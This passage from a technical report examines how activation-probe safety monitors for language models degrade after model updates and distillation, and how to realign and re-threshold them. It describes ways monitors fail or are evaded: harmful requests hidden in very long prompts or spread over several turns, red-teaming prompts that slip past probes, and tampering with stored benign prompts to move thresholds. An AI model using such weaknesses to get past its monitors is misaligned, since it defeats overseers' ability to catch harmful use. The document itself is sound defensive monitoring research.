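Duan tested realignment on 216 combinations of settings such as the monitor, update and layer. The old monitor needed no repair in 105 of these, and realignment repaired it in the other 111. Realignment failed badly when Duan replaced the map between the two models with a random rotation or fitted it on mismatched pairs, so the repair depended on a real correspondence between the models.

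The criterion for a successful repair was lenient. A repair had to recover half of the lost AUC or bring the AUC above 0.70, so a monitor that had fallen from 0.95 to 0.85 would count as repaired at 0.90. But the typical recovery was much better. Privacy monitors had lost 0.13 to 0.15 AUC, and the best realigned versions reached 0.853 to 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update. Harmfulness monitors reached 0.954 to 0.958 after repair, compared with 0.951 before the update.

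Duan doesn't specify which fitting method to use, so Shire and Kim tried both and measured the false positive rate at the old threshold. The table shows how often that rate differed from its 1% target by more than a factor of 1.5.

| Type of update | Ridge map | Procrustes map |
|---|---|---|
| Base model to chat model or new version | 9 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Later versions and post-training steps | 9 of 9 | 4 of 9 |
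| LoRA fine-tuning | 9 of 9 | 3 of 9 |

These results are compatible with Duan's because AUC depends only on the order of the scores. A map can restore that order and still compress or shift the scores relative to the threshold.

Regression tends to narrow the spread of realigned scores. The realigned score is roughly the best linear guess at the old score, and such guesses vary less than the old scores do. If the two have a correlation of 0.9, the guesses have 0.9 times the spread. A threshold 2.33 standard deviations above the benign average would then be 2.59 of the new, smaller standard deviations above it, and would flag about 0.5% of benign prompts instead of 1%. This narrowing may be only part of the explanation, since Shire and Kim's specific prediction about how far each map would narrow the scores failed in an earlier run. Changes in the mean and spread accounted for the Procrustes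 rates in every test, but for only 56% and 63% of the ridge rates in the two groups of public updates, so ridge regression seems to change the shape of the score distribution as well.

Many of Duan's monitors had lost their ability to rank examples correctly, whereas none of Shire and Kim's had lost enough of it to need repair. Duan didn't measure false positives at a fixed threshold, so the 111 repaired monitors may have had the wrong false positive rate too. A developer who realigns a detector should therefore set its threshold again afterwards, although neither study tested doing both.

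### Re-setting the threshold

To reset a threshold for a 1% false positive rate, a developer runs 1,000 benign prompts through the updated model, sorts their scores and puts the threshold at the tenth highest. The probe stays the same. The developer needs no new labels, but does need the prompts, because scores from the old model can't be used to set the new threshold.

Shire and Kim tested this on the seven updates behind the first row of the table above, two of them with a second set of prompts. On separate benign prompts, the false-positive rate, averaged over many random splits of the data, was 0.98 to 1.02 times the target with stored prompts and 0.96 to 1.02 times with fresh ones. Re-setting the threshold only once is less precise because the result depends on about ten high-scoring prompts. The standard error is then about 0.3 percentage points, so the true rate could easily be 0.7%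 or 1.3%. With 5,000 prompts, it falls to about 0.14 points.

Re-setting a probe's threshold controls false alarms but can't restore a lost ability to rank harmful prompts above benign ones. Before the Mistral update that raised false positives to 15%, the probe caught 40% of harmful prompts. After the update, it caught 79% at the old threshold and 35% at the re-set one. The drop would be much larger for a probe that lost more of this ability. If its AUC fell from 0.90 to 0.74 and its scores were Gaussian, re-setting the threshold would keep false positives at 1%, but the probe would catch 8% of harmful prompts, down from 30%.

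Some teams use one detector at several thresholds, for example one for logging and a higher one for blocking. *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (2026) keeps these thresholds consistent across model releases by converting each raw score into the share of benign examples that score at least as high. Each release gets its own conversion, so a converted threshold of 1% flags about 1% of benign examples in every release.

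One shortcut for repairing a probe is to update the means and standard deviations it uses to scale activations. Shire and Kim found that this works only when the new prompts have a mix of harmful and benign examples like the one in the probe's training data. On mostly benign traffic, it raised false positives to between 5 and 24 times the target. The old means came from a set that was half harmful, so replacing them with averages from benign prompts moves benign prompts towards the harmful side.

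The other shortcut is to adjust the threshold on live traffic so that the detector flags the same share of all prompts as before. This works only while the share of harmful prompts stays constant. When that share rose from 1% to 5% in Shire and Kim's simulations, the threshold moved up and the detection rate fell to between 21% and 32%.

The stored prompts also have to resemble the traffic the detector will monitor. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) illustrates the risk of false alarms with a guardrail that compares texts instead of activations. The guardrail raised no alerts on 192 benign replies from either of two models. After the request templates and source formats changed, it flagged 8% of one model's benign replies and 36% of the other's at the same threshold. A general set of harmless questions would therefore be a poor reference for a coding assistant.

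The stored prompts also need protection, because anyone who can alter them can influence the threshold. A developer should restrict write access and review any additions. Whenever they set the threshold again, they should first check that the files haven't changed.

### Which warning signs work

A team has to know when a detector needs repair. Shire and Kim compared several checks on 156 combinations of update and layer. They counted a combination as damaged if the false-positive rate had at least doubled or halved.

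| Check | Data needed | Damaged cases flagged | Undamaged cases passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC fell by 0.05 or ended below 0.70 | Labelled prompts | 2% | 100% |
| Estimated false-positive rate | Stored benign prompts | 92% | 90% |
| Direct count of benign prompts flagged | Stored benign prompts | 94% | 89% |
| Any change in the score distribution | Stored benign prompts | 97% | 54% |

The estimate uses the same means and standard deviations as the two-moment model, but treats benign scores as Gaussian. The estimated change in the false-positive rate is

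$$G=\frac{1-\Phi\big((T-\mu_1)/\sigma_1\big)}{1-\Phi\big((T-\mu_0)/\sigma_0\big)}.$$

The check raises a warning if $G$ is at least 2 or at most 0.5. In the earlier example, where the mean rose to 0.8 and the standard deviation to 1.5, $G$ is above 15.

The comparison makes AUC look less useful than it is, because it counts only damage to the false-positive rate, which AUC doesn't measure. If harmful prompts start to score lower and benign scores don't change, the detector misses more attacks but its false-positive rate stays the same, so a check on benign prompts won't reveal the problem. A team therefore needs to test AUC as well as the false-positive rate.

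The angle of rotation is a poor substitute for either. In Tsatsos's distilled students, the safety direction rotated by more than 30° with almost no change in AUC. Measuring the angle also doesn't save any labelling, because computing a safety direction requires labelled safe and unsafe prompts.

A detector can also get worse at catching one kind of harm without this showing in the overall figures. In some of Shire and Kim's updated models, detection of a single category fell by at least 10 percentage points, and in some of these both the AUC rule and the rate estimate missed the drop. A check using 47 to 99 labelled harmful prompts per category flagged all eight of the clearest cases, but they designed it after seeing those cases, so it may do less well on new ones.

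A team with many monitors may not have time to retest them all after a model update. Duan trained a model to predict which monitors would lose the most AUC before they were tested on the update. A team with time to recheck 30% of its monitors would find up to 38 percentage points more of the large drops with these predictions than with simpler methods. The training data included no distillations, so a team releasing a distilled model shouldn't use the predictor to decide which monitors to skip.

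### What a production probe has to withstand

A detector can pass all these checks on short prompts and still fail in a product. Kramár and colleagues trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, then tested them under conditions that most academic datasets don't include. Some prompts were close to a million tokens long, with the harmful request before, after or between large blocks of code. In other tests, the conversation became malicious only after several turns.

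| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Long ordinary prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 14% | 99% | 63% | 0.5% |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 11% | 2% | 5% | 13.6% |
| Attention probe, highest ten-token average | 9% | 3% | 26% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a classifier | 9% | 6% | 14% | 0.7% |

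Averaging fails because it dilutes the signal. If 100 tokens score +5 and 900,000 others score −1, the average is still about −1. Using the highest running average solves this but gives a long benign prompt many chances to trigger a false alarm. The attention probe in the third row learns how much weight to give each token within a short window, which kept both missed detections and false alarms low on long prompts. Kramár and colleagues trained it only on shorter prompts. Training an ordinary attention probe on long prompts cost 22 times as much.

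Tsatsos averaged over the last eight tokens of short prompts. This method would miss a harmful request near the start of a long prompt. A detector could use the highest-scoring window instead, but that score depends on extreme values, which distillation might change more than averages. Nobody has tested whether it does, so a developer should include long benign prompts when re-setting the threshold and long harmful prompts in the detection test.

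Kramár and colleagues used separate training, validation and test prompts, drawn from different distributions. For example, they chose the threshold using ordinary non-coding prompts and tested it on coding prompts. The chosen threshold minimised a weighted average of errors, with weights of 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on legitimate security questions. Ordinary requests vastly outnumber attacks, so even a low false-alarm rate on them affects many users.

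They also recommend using a probe to classify the clear cases and a language model to classify the uncertain ones. Passing about 8% of prompts to the language model gave a lower error rate than either classifier alone, though with wide error bars. The uncertain range has a threshold at each end, and a developer would have to reset both after distillation.

Even the strongest probes weren't robust to deliberate evasion. The attention probe in the table missed 42% of the prompts in an automated red-teaming set, and the Gemini classifier missed 21%. Repairing a detector after distillation can at best restore the protection it gave before.

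### A sequence for a student of the same width

Suppose a company has a probe that detects harmful requests on a starting model and wants to use it on the distilled student, with a target false-positive rate of 1%. The numbers in this example are illustrative.

1. **Measure a baseline on text alone.** The team trains a simple classifier on the characters of the probe's training prompts and tests both on prompts from another source. The text classifier has an AUC of 0.72, and the probe has 0.93 on the starting model, so the probe is worth keeping. Tsatsos used this baseline in the study of distilled models.

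2. **Test the ranking.** The unchanged probe has an AUC of 0.92 on the student, so the team moves on. If the AUC had been 0.80, the team would have tried realignment first. Tsatsos tested unchanged probes on four distilled students, but the case for realigning them rests on other kinds of fine-tuning.

3. **Re-set the threshold.** The old threshold flags 4.2% of benign prompts on the student. The team sets a new one on 5,000 benign prompts from its own product and confirms on separate prompts that it flags about 1%. Tsatsos found that old probes flagged more benign prompts on distilled students, but the evidence for this repair comes from chat models and other updates.

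4. **Measure detection on labelled harmful prompts.** The probe catches 37% overall but only 12% in one category. With 50 prompts in that category, the standard error is about 5 percentage points, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the gap. Checking each category after distillation is also an inference from other updates.

5. **Retrain if detection is still too low.** The team adds labelled examples from the weak category, trains a new probe on the student's activations, and repeats the earlier steps on prompts that weren't in the training set. Tsatsos trained new probes on all four students, and they ranked prompts slightly better than the old ones did.

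The table shows how the overall results might develop, assuming Gaussian scores.

| Detector | AUC | Benign prompts flagged | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old probe on starting model | 0.93 | 1.0% | 41% |
| Old probe on student, old threshold | 0.92 | 4.2% | 60% |
| Old probe on student, new threshold | 0.92 | 1.0% | 37% |
| New probe on student, new threshold | 0.94 | 1.0% | 45% |

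The second row has the highest detection rate only because the probe flags four times as many benign prompts as intended. If a language model reviewed every flag, the team might accept more false alarms from the probe. At a 5% false-positive rate, the old probe would catch about 63% of harmful prompts on the student.

### A sequence for a student of a different width

If the company's only detector was built for a larger teacher, the company should first check whether anyone has a suitable probe for the student's starting model. That unmodified probe would run on the student, and the company could then follow the sequence above.

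Otherwise, the team has to move the teacher's probe. It can use angles to shared example prompts, as Bakker and Louizos did, or fit a ridge map from the student's activations to the teacher's. A version of Procrustes that uses a rectangular matrix also works for models of different widths. No experiment has isolated how well either method moves a safety probe from a teacher to its smaller student.

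The text baseline matters more here because a moved probe usually ranks prompts less well. Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that the text classifier has an AUC of 0.72, and that the teacher's probe has an AUC of 0.94 on the teacher but 0.84 when moved to the student. The moved probe still beats the text classifier, but at a 1% false-positive rate it would catch only about 18% of harmful prompts, while a new probe with an AUC of 0.91 would catch about 33%.

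The team should set the threshold from scratch on benign prompts run through the student, since no experiment has shown that a teacher's threshold carries over. The team also needs labelled harmful prompts to measure detection. If it has several hundred beyond those reserved for testing, training a new probe on the student is probably the better choice. Tsatsos's probes, for example, needed only 450 training prompts in total.
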